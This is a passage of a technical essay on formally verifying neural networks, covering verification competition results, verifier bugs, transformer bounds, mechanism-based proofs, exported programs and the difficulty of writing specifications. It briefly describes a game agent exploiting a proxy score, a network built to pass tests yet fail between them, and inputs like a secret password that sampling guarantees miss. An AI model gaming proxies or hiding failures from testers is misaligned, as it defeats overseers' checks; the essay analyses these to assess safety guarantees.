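The overall success rate of 94% is hard to interpret. Nearly a third of the questions concern the tiny sentence classifiers. For some image benchmarks, contributors had removed the questions that a simple verifier could answer. Many of the networks also had adversarial or certified training, so they are not the ordinarily trained networks that the two sides disagree about.

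The collision-avoidance networks are the best case for verification after training. Each of the 45 networks has 300 ReLU units and five inputs describing the positions and movements of two aircraft. The requirements cover whole regions of situations rather than the neighbourhood of one example. When researchers first verified these networks in 2017, a question took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 questions, with a limit of about two minutes each. In 47 cases the answer was that the network breaks its requirement, and these results are also useful because each includes an input on which it does so.

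Even the best verifier cannot prove a false property, and this may be a larger obstacle for ordinarily trained networks than the number of cases to check. For the small image classifiers, the winning verifier found a violation in 127 of 180 questions, but these totals combine nine networks, only three of which had ordinary training.

Some questions remain open even about networks trained to be provable. For another benchmark, researchers ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 questions about six networks with certified training, and it ran out of time on 2,994. For small changes to CIFAR-10 images, the time-out rate was 6.6% for the standard network and 14.3% for a wider version. The wider network was more accurate on unaltered images but had lower certified accuracy, 60.3% against 66.0%.

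One of two benchmarks directly relevant to the complexity results contains networks that encode logical formulas with up to 100 variables and 500 clauses, much like the networks in the NP-completeness proofs. The tool α,β-CROWN answered all 100 questions correctly. NP-completeness describes how difficulty grows with problem size, so it doesn't prevent a tool from solving small problems quickly.

The other uses a tool called ReluSplitter, which rewrites a network to compute the same function with more unstable units. For example, when x is between −1 and 1, ReLU(x + 2) − x is always 2, and a verifier can prove this without splitting because the unit is stable. The expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) + 2 − x is also always 2, but both of its units are unstable, and the best straight-line bound on it is 2.5. To prove that the output stays below 2.2, the verifier has to split. In the competition, α,β-CROWN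 and one other tool still solved all 120 of these questions, while a baseline that only computes bounds, without splitting, solved 52.

### Can people rely on the verifier's answer?

A verification method can be sound and still give wrong answers if the program that implements it has bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, including claimed violations without a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 such answers. Another tool had 955, partly because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples.

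False approvals are harder to catch than false alarms, because they are exposed only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, while the winning tool proved 123. The people who built the benchmark had already removed nearly all images on which an attack succeeds, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. A program that approved everything would have scored as well as ACT, and ACT was also penalised on two other benchmarks, so its 200 proofs are doubtful.

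The remedy is for verifiers to return a proof that a much simpler program can check. Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal for the competition. Until then, a verdict of "safe" is strong evidence but not the kind of proof that came with Dijkstra's programs.

### What a large parameter count shows

VGG16 has 138 million weights, and the winner answered all 18 questions about it. It was also the largest network in the 2025 competition, so the maximum size did not grow. Each question concerns one photograph and specified changes to it, ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values, so the 18 proofs cover only those photographs and changes. A one-pixel change is easy to track through the first layer, because each unit there takes input from a patch of 3 by 3 pixels. At most 576 of the layer's 3.2 million units can be affected. The others keep fixed values, so the verifier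 doesn't have to split them.

Deshmukh and colleagues report scaling verification to a "production" model with 105.8 million weights, which assigns transport equipment to cargo flights. They tested ten problems, allowing the inputs to vary by 5%, and the verifier returned proofs for four and counterexamples for six. They describe the four proofs as showing that the plan still satisfies constraints such as weight limits. But their method checks only that the network's preferred answer stays the same, so a plan that overloaded an aircraft could pass. They also report peak memory use of 380 megabytes, although the weights alone would fill more than 400 at the usual precision. The reported model size is therefore weak evidence that verification scales.

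Their results for ordinary training are more informative, though the inconsistencies in their other figures call for caution. For a small CIFAR-10 network with no special training, the verifier certified 55% of images for changes of 0.002, 13% for changes of 0.004 and none for changes of 0.008. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the smallest possible change in an ordinary digital image is about 0.004. The 0.002 range therefore contains no other such image, and the verifier certified no images at twice the smallest change. This fits De Palma's finding that the verifier could certify almost no images for an adversarially trained teacher.

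Language models are much larger. DeepSeek-V3, whose developer published its weights in 2024, has 671 billion of them, nearly 5,000 times as many as VGG16 and about nine million times as many as the vision transformers in the competition. Another difficulty is that a one-pixel change has no useful counterpart for a chatbot. People want guarantees about every conversation, which means covering a vast number of inputs that can differ in every position.

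Tool builders have responded partly by offering weaker guarantees. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) write in *NNV3* that exact analysis can become intractable because the computation grows exponentially with the number of unstable units. For larger networks, their tool has a probabilistic mode based on sampling. To see how such a guarantee works, suppose we draw 999 inputs at random from the permitted region and record how close each output comes to the limit. One more random input is equally likely to take any rank among the thousand, so the chance that it comes closer than all the others is at most 1 in 1,000. This takes only 999 runs of the network and no knowledge of its weights. But the guarantee holds only for inputs drawn in the same way, so it doesn't cover an attacker who deliberately enters a secret password.

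The same tool can also prove that a property holds for a range of weights, which is useful because developers often round weights to save memory. On a network for handwritten digits, Tumlin and colleagues let every weight in one layer vary by about as much as rounding to 8 bits would change it. They proved that the classification stayed correct for 69 of 100 images, while an earlier method could prove this for only 13. They varied one layer at a time, but rounding a real network usually changes all of them. Their method becomes much slower when the varied layer is wide or when several layers vary at once.

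### Transformers are harder to bound

The vision transformers in the competition have about 1/2,000 as many weights as VGG16, and their designers had simplified them for verification, using only two or three layers and three attention heads. Even so, 77 of the 200 questions about them were left unresolved.

Attention is the main reason, because its products of two input-dependent quantities, q and k, are not linear even when every ReLU is fixed. Verifiers therefore enclose the product between flat planes. If q and k both lie between −1 and 1, two valid upper limits are:

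- q · k ≤ 1 + q − k
- q · k ≤ 1 − q + k

Both planes are exact when q = k = 1. At q = 1 and k = −1, where the true product is −1, the second plane is still exact but the first gives 3. At the opposite corner, q = −1 and k = 1, the first is exact and the second gives 3. Taking the smaller of the two limits would be at least as tight everywhere, but the result is not a flat plane, and the number of flat pieces would multiply from layer to layer.

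Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, get around this by rewriting the combined limit with a ReLU. The smaller of two numbers a and b equals a − ReLU(a − b), so the limit here is 1 + q − k − ReLU(2(q − k)). Verifiers already have good methods for bounding a ReLU with a line of adjustable slope. One slope gives the first plane, another gives the second, and intermediate slopes give planes between them. The tool can then search for the slope that gives the tightest final bound.

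They tested this on ten classifiers that judge whether a text expresses a positive or negative opinion, including a compressed language model called TinyBERT. Each classifier had 140 tasks, which were to check whether its verdict stays the same if the numbers that represent some of the words move by at most ε. The new bounds were clearly tighter than the previous best method's on most of the 1,400 tasks. The method is sound but not complete, so it may return a false alarm. Liu and colleagues describe transformer verification as still at a very early stage. Their models return one label for a text, so the results don't cover chatbots.

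The sentence classifiers in the competition handle language in another way. A large model, which nobody verifies, does the hard part of understanding language and turns each sentence into 30 numbers. A network with 4,000 weights then decides, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The benchmark's builders took a sentence, generated rephrasings of it, and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The verifier must show that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. It proved this for 418 boxes and refuted it for 662. A counterexample may be a point that no real sentence produces, and a proof doesn't cover a new rephrasing that lands outside the box.

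### Proofs that use the network's mechanism

The verifiers described so far don't depend on understanding how a network does its task. Someone who has worked out the mechanism might write a much shorter proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in 2024 with small transformers with a single attention layer, trained to find the largest number in a short list.

With four positions and 64 possible numbers, there are 16,777,216 lists, so running the network on all of them gives its exact accuracy. The researchers looked for proofs that take less computation. Each proof has two parts, a program that reads the weights and returns a number, and an argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program on a trained network completes the proof, and the proof's length is the amount of computation this takes.

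Roughly, the mechanism they relied on is that the network pays more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into its output. A simplified calculation shows how this shortens a proof. Suppose the attention score of 50 exceeds the score of every number up to 45 by at least 3, whatever number is in the last position. In a list with one 50 and three numbers up to 45, the 50 then receives at least 1/(1 + 3e^(−3)), or about 87%, of the attention. If the copying step is strong enough that the remaining 13% can't change the result, this one calculation proves the network right on all 389,344 such lists.

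Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tested them on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. The researchers found that a short proof seemed to require more understanding of the network's mechanism, and that a more faithful account of it led to a tighter bound. Proof length and tightness are therefore a way to test an explanation, since a plausible one that leaves out something important will give a poor bound.

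The main obstacle was noise in the weights. Training leaves small irregularities that play no part in the mechanism, and a short proof can't examine each of them, so it must allow for the worst case. Suppose 100 irregularities each shift a score up or down by 0.1. If their directions are random, the total shift is typically about 1, but the worst case is 10. When the right answer leads by 5, the network is almost always correct, but the proof fails because it must allow for a shift of 10. In a deeper network, these worst-case errors build up from layer to layer.

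Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross have since studied networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects, which gives 14,400 possible inputs. Their proof ran three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. Earlier published explanations of such networks yielded no useful bound. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues studied the ReLU layers of networks that add numbers and keep the remainder, looking for bounds that need compute only in proportion to the number of weights.

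These networks were trained without a proof in mind, so the results count against the claim that gradient descent leaves nothing for a proof to use. But the networks are small enough that brute force works, and understanding each kind took a great deal of effort. The guarantees also cover only average accuracy. A network proved to be at least 95% accurate on the lists of four numbers may still be wrong on up to 838,860 of them, and the proof doesn't identify all of those lists.

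### Exporting what the network knows

For the task of finding the largest number, there is an easier route to a guarantee:

```
def largest(numbers):
    best = numbers[0]
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

After each step, `best` is one of the numbers in the list and at least as large as every number examined so far. This proves the program correct for lists of any length, without anyone studying a network's weights. Tegmark's proposal to extract algorithms into verified software generalises this. In *Provably Safe AI*, he calls the method vericoding. A person writes a formal specification, an AI system writes a program and a proof that the program meets it, and a small checker verifies the proof. He says such a checker can be as short as 300 lines of Python, so people can trust the result even if the program and proof are too long to read.

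Tegmark reported in November 2025 that AI systems succeeded on 82% of such tasks in Dafny, a language with a built-in automatic prover, 44% in Rust, a widely used programming language, and 27% in Lean, where proofs are usually written out in more detail. When people supplied the program and the AI only had to prove it correct, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. He expected the numbers to improve soon, and AI systems have advanced a good deal since. The checker rejects failed attempts and nobody deploys them, so a 27% success rate doesn't mean that 73% of the programs are unsafe.

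Most software written by AI has not been proved correct. For example, the verifier vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, was built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It answered 3,108 questions correctly and none incorrectly, a better record than most verifiers written by people. But these results come from testing, which Dijkstra did not consider enough. A verifier would be a good candidate for Tegmark's method, since "never approve a network that violates the specification" is an exact requirement.

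The construction reply does hold for an exported program, which comes with its proof and so meets all three premises. The network that wrote it is an untrusted source of proposals, like the random search in STOKE, so its weights no longer matter. But anyone who replies this way concedes much of the critics' case. The guarantee depends on leaving the trained network out of the product, so it cannot support a claim that a deployed network is safe.

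Much then depends on how much of a network's ability the export preserves. Tegmark illustrates his proposal with a scientist who invents a new algorithm for flying a rocket to a space station. He says people would ask for the code and verify it rather than have the scientist fly the rocket. Verification works here because physicists can write down how the rocket moves and engineers can state where it should end up.

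Object recognition seems harder to capture in a short program. Programmers tried for decades to write rules for recognising objects in photographs, but trained networks far outperformed those rules. We could export a network's skill as a program that stores all its weights in a table, but that program would be the same network and just as hard to prove things about. A shorter program might be easier to verify but much worse at recognising cats. The same applies to conversation, translation and medical judgement, where most of the skill seems to lie in a very large number of small regularities.

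If, as Tegmark conjectures, the exportable share of a network's knowledge grows with its intelligence, this remainder will shrink. He argues that cats can't write code at all, while people can turn a modest fraction of what they know into programs. That is suggestive, but people also became much better programmers without learning to write down how they recognise a face. The success rates for vericoding don't test the conjecture either, because they measure how often a system can write a program for a given specification, not what share of its own abilities it can put into programs. A better test would compare a model's performance on many tasks with that of stand-alone programs the model writes for them, and check whether the gap narrows from one generation of models to the next.

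Exporting also makes the specification more important, because the AI system writes everything else. Suppose the specification of `largest` requires only that the result be at least as large as every number in the list. For lists of 64-bit integers, a program that always returns the largest 64-bit integer meets this requirement, and any checker will accept a one-line proof that it does.

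## What is there to prove when nobody can write the specification?

The weak specification of `largest` is easy to repair by adding that the result must be a member of the list. But nobody knows how to write a complete specification for many of the tasks people give to neural networks, such as recognising a face. This is a second gap between designed and trained systems. Premise 3 of the construction reply requires a proof that the system has the property its builders want, so somebody must first state that property exactly, and developers often use training because they can't do that.

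Ordinary programs often have natural requirements, such as that the program must finish. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that it may be unclear what correctness means for a neural network. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) asked what the specification would be for the part of a self-driving car that distinguishes people from other objects. They thought such specifications were hard to write, and perhaps impossible for tasks that involve a version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation.

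### Defining a dog

Suppose a builder wants to prove that a network recognises dogs in 1,024 by 1,024 pixel images. Each pixel has three colour values, so the specification must be a function of 3,145,728 numbers that returns the probability that the image shows what people call a dog. We could perhaps write such a function for a ball, by describing its shape and calculating how it looks from each side, but nobody knows how to do this for dogs. The best definition we have is probably another network that learned from labelled photographs.

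Using a network as its own specification makes the proof circular. If the builder defines a dog as whatever the network f labels a dog, the theorem to prove is f(x) = f(x), which is also true of a network that labels every cat a dog. If the definition is a second network g, the builder can try to prove that f agrees with g. But that would show f is correct only where g is, and proving g correct would require another specification.

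Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) argue in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that if people could describe every possible stop sign in terms of pixels, they could turn the description into a detector and wouldn't need machine learning. This argument works for recognition, where the specification itself gives the answer for each input, but not for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. For example, a network could propose solutions to a logical formula with 300 variables. The formula is the specification, and a few lines of code can check a proposal, but nobody knows a fast way to find a solution for every such formula.

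### Using a network as the specification

Xie and colleagues accept the circularity openly and allow networks inside an otherwise logical specification, an approach they call neuro-symbolic verification. Let f be a network that steers a car from camera images, and let g be a "specification network" that someone has trained only to detect stop signs. The requirement is then:

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

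Both networks consist of weighted sums and ReLUs, so a verifier can treat them as one larger network and search for an image on which g returns "yes" and f does not brake. Xie and colleagues had to extend the verifier Marabou to do this. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that mainstream specification languages can't express requirements about several networks at once.

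If the proof succeeds, f fails to brake for a real stop sign only when g misses that sign too. So if g misses one sign in a hundred, f misses at most one in a hundred. But the figure for g has to come from tests, so the guarantee about real signs is no better than those tests. With the proof, the car doesn't have to run g. The builder could get the same guarantee without a proof about f by running g in the car and braking whenever it returns "yes", as in Melo and colleagues' output mask.

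The two networks may also share a blind spot. If neither network's training photographs contain snow, both may miss a sign half covered in it, and the proof will still succeed. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training g on different data, preferably with a different architecture. They also suggest that regulators could supply reference networks.

Xie and colleagues tested the idea on very small networks, most with fewer than 110 hidden units, that classified handwritten digits and traffic signs. One requirement was that whenever the specification network g recognised a particular class, the network being verified, f, had to give the same answer. The verifier proved this for all ten classes of traffic sign. For the digits, it found counterexamples in every case but one, where it ran out of time. Nobody had trained the networks to meet the requirement, and Xie and colleagues think the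 traffic-sign networks passed because the images were only 16 by 16 pixels. The requirement would also hold if g never recognised the class, so a proof means little unless we know how accurate g is.

Verifiers also tend to return useless counterexamples, since most possible images are random noise. Xie and colleagues addressed this with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input and usually does so badly on inputs unlike its training data. They limited one requirement to images that the autoencoder reproduced closely. The counterexamples they show then looked like digits, whereas without the limit they couldn't find one that looked close to the original data. But the limited guarantee doesn't cover real images that the autoencoder reproduces badly, and a network is most likely to fail on unusual images.

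### Requirements that people can write exactly

Most specifications for networks have the form "for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds", where P describes the inputs the specification covers and Q describes the acceptable outputs. Fairness specifications have a slightly different form that compares two inputs. The table shows how much some common requirements cover.

| Requirement | Exact statement | What a proof leaves open |
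|---|---|---|
| Valid score | The output is always between 0 and 1 | Whether the score is right |
| Robustness | Every image within a given distance of this photograph gets the same answer | Whether the answer is right, and all other photographs |
| Fairness | Two applicants who differ only in sex get the same result | Other inputs that reveal an applicant's sex |
| Collision avoidance | The car stays at least a metre from every object | Whether the assumed motion and sensor readings are accurate |
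| Honesty | None known | – |
| Harmlessness | None known | – |

A specification of honesty would have to determine, for every text a model could write, what the text claims, whether the claim is true, and whether the model has reason to think so. A specification of harmlessness that included the rule "never help a forger" would have to define "help" and "forger" in terms of strings of characters, but the same explanation of how banks check signatures might help an auditor or a forger.

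Sometimes even an omission is harmful. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) imagines a model that has to write a secure chat program without helping anyone attack software. The model notices an unknown flaw in a widely used library and avoids the faulty function with an odd workaround. It doesn't mention the flaw, but the workaround may show an attacker where to look.

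Seshia and colleagues address the problem of perception by specifying the whole system instead of the learned part. The requirement that a car keep a minimum distance from every object doesn't mention any network, and nobody has to define a pedestrian in pixels. *VERIFAI* (2019) describes a toolkit that analyses a perception network in this way, as part of the complete system. This works well when the consequence that matters is physical and measurable, but less well for the rule "give way to pedestrians", which requires somebody to say what counts as a pedestrian. Even the distance rule may need some recognition, because a car that treats every drifting plastic bag as an obstacle will often stop unnecessarily.

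An exact rule also has to refer to the numbers that the network receives. If the network's input is distance in metres divided by 100, a rule about cars less than 20 metres away must refer to inputs below 0.2. *Vehicle* (2024) proposes a tool that lets people write the rule in terms of the original problem and translates it automatically. Camera images have no such simple formula. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) therefore states limits on a driving network's commands over ranges of learned numbers that stand for images. The limits on the commands are exact, but whether those ranges contain the images a car will encounter again depends on something learned.

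### Training on preferences and principles

Melo and colleagues avoid these difficulties by assuming that a computable judge function already expresses what people want. They deal mainly with inner alignment, which is whether a system pursues the objective its makers specified, rather than outer alignment, which is whether that objective is the right one. They mention a standard example of a wrong objective, a game-playing agent that collects points in an unintended way because its makers rewarded the score instead of finishing the game. Their construction would still work with a judge that accepts any high score. It would also work with a trained network as the judge, since a network is computable, and the system would then provably return only answers that the network accepts.

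Chatbot developers use something similar to a learned judge, but during training. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the chatbot to score highly with that network. Other methods learn from the comparisons directly or generate feedback from a list of written principles. Großmann treats these methods as attempts to build an aligned system "by construction", but argues that they aim at a proxy. The preferences or principles are finite, the model has to generalise from them to new situations, and they may not capture what people intended. Großmann cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which stronger optimisation of a proxy score first improved performance on the reference standard and then made it worse.

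By Dijkstra's standard, even "construction with respect to a proxy" is too generous a description of training on preferences. His method would prove that the system always satisfies the proxy, leaving only the question of whether the proxy is the right one. Training on preferences, like other ordinary training, gives no such proof, so the chatbot may still write answers that the judge network would score very badly. So there are two gaps, one between what people want and the proxy, and another between the proxy and the trained network. The output mask closes the second, but nothing in the construction reply closes the first.

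Großmann also doubts that there is a single right target. A model could follow people's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values, and these conflict, differ between people and change over time. A model's behaviour may itself change them, and so alter the standard by which people later judge the model.

The usual reply is that safety requires much less than a full account of human values. *A list of core AI safety problems* suggests specifying the absence of a catastrophe and perhaps a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* presents driving as a near-term application and doesn't claim that the approach solves AI safety in general. Großmann agrees in part, saying that narrow, well-specified objectives can be achieved under restricted conditions, such as when an agent may take only approved actions.

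The disagreement is sharper over ambitious versions of the reply. *A Framework for Ensuring Robust and Reliable AI Systems*, by Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, proposes combining a safety specification, a verifier and a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. Großmann objects that the guarantees depend on the specification and the world model, and that an accurate world model is a strong assumption in an open environment. But every proof about a physical system depends on a model, so the objection matters most where an accurate model is hard to build. The proof about the simulated drone assumed its equations of motion, and engineers can describe a drone's motion well. A definition of "catastrophe" is shorter than a definition of everything people value, but it still has to cover many kinds of event, and the world model would have to predict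 them. A narrower rule, such as "the machine starts only if two named people have signed the request", avoids most of this difficulty because software can check the signatures.

### Can finitely many tests certify a network?

Agarwal presents another obstacle, which would apply even if somebody had written the specification. The "statistical barrier" is the claim that a verifier that is sound and fast can't also be complete, because it has time to examine only finitely many inputs. The proof has three steps:

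1. For any finite set of test inputs, there is an aligned system and a misaligned one that give the same outputs on all of them.
2. A verifier that tests only those inputs must give both systems the same verdict.
3. If it approves both, it isn't sound. If it rejects both, it isn't complete.

Agarwal illustrates this with a system that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and returns 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 isn't, but their outputs differ only when x is between 0.04 and 0.06. Agarwal concludes that even a verifier with vastly more computing power can't tell them apart without testing an input in that range.

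The second step is the weak one, because it assumes that the verifier learns about the system only by running it. But Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, and a verifier that can read θ only has to compare it with 0.05. This check is sound, complete and fast, and it covers infinitely many values of x without testing any of them. Even a verifier that can't read θ can test x = 0.05 if it knows the form of the system. The output is 1 exactly when θ is below 0.05, so this test wrongly rejects only the system with θ = 0.05.

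Agarwal's own experiment also contradicts the assumption. It uses a network with two inputs and one layer of 32 ReLU units, which should return at least 0.5 whenever both inputs are between 0.5 and 1. Interval bounds proved this for a box that contains infinitely many inputs and covers 49% of the region, but not for larger boxes. Agarwal attributes the failure on the full region to the statistical barrier.

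There are two simpler explanations. The trained network was right on 95% of a grid of test points, so the requirement may be false for part of the region, in which case a sound verifier should not approve the network. Interval bounds are also loose, as the example with a = b = 0.8 showed. A better verifier could settle the question. Each of the 32 units divides the plane of inputs along at most one line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so the verifier would have at most 529 easy problems to solve.

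Agarwal also claims that the statistical barrier does not depend on the NP-hardness results and would remain even if P = NP, that is, if every problem in NP had a fast solution. This is wrong for ReLU networks with linear requirements. Finding a violation is a problem in NP, so if P = NP, a fast verifier could always find a violation or establish that none exists. For these networks, the statistical barrier therefore adds nothing to Agarwal's semantic barrier, which depends on NP-hardness.

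The argument is correct for people who can only test a system, such as an auditor who can send questions to a company's model but can't see its weights. ReLU networks are flexible enough to make the first step true. Suppose the auditor tests a network with one input at 0.500 and 0.501 and finds nothing wrong. Consider this addition to the network's output:

1,000,000 · (ReLU(x − 0.5) − 2 · ReLU(x − 0.5005) + ReLU(x − 0.501))

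Three extra units can add a term to a network's output that is 0 at two test points and everywhere outside them, but 500 halfway between them. The network can then pass both tests and fail between them. The auditor could not rule this out by testing more points, because there would always be a gap between some of them.

Random tests can still put an upper limit on how often a system fails, as the sampling mode of Tumlin and colleagues' tool does. But if that limit is 0.1% and people ask the system a hundred million questions, it could fail a hundred thousand times.

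### Learning the definition from examples

Agarwal's argument applies better to the specification than to the network. A verifier has access to a network's weights but not to what people mean by "dog". Developers can only ask people about particular photographs, so they are in the same position as the auditor. Two definitions can agree on every labelled photograph but disagree about wolf hybrids, and the labels can't show which definition people have in mind. Developers can ask about wolf hybrids, but only if they think of them first.

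Learning theory, which Agarwal cites for the impossibility, also shows what examples can achieve. Suppose the candidates are all the definitions that fit into 1,000 bits, one of them is right, and the labels contain no mistakes. A learner picks any candidate that agrees with all the examples. The number of random examples that makes this choice at least 99% accurate, with a probability of at least 99%, is at most

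(1,000 · ln 2 + ln 100) / 0.01 ≈ 70,000

The first term accounts for the number of candidates and the second for the chance of an unlucky sample, while dividing by 0.01 sets the permitted error at 1%. If the definition is a network with 138 million 32-bit weights, the formula requires about 300 billion examples. Networks often learn well from far fewer, partly because training tends to produce simple functions, but the formula gives no guarantee in those cases.

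Even the guarantee for 1,000 bits allows the learned definition to misclassify up to 1% of photographs, and it covers only photographs drawn in the same way as the examples. If the learned definition becomes the specification, a verifier can prove that a second network agrees with it on every image, including those the definition gets wrong.
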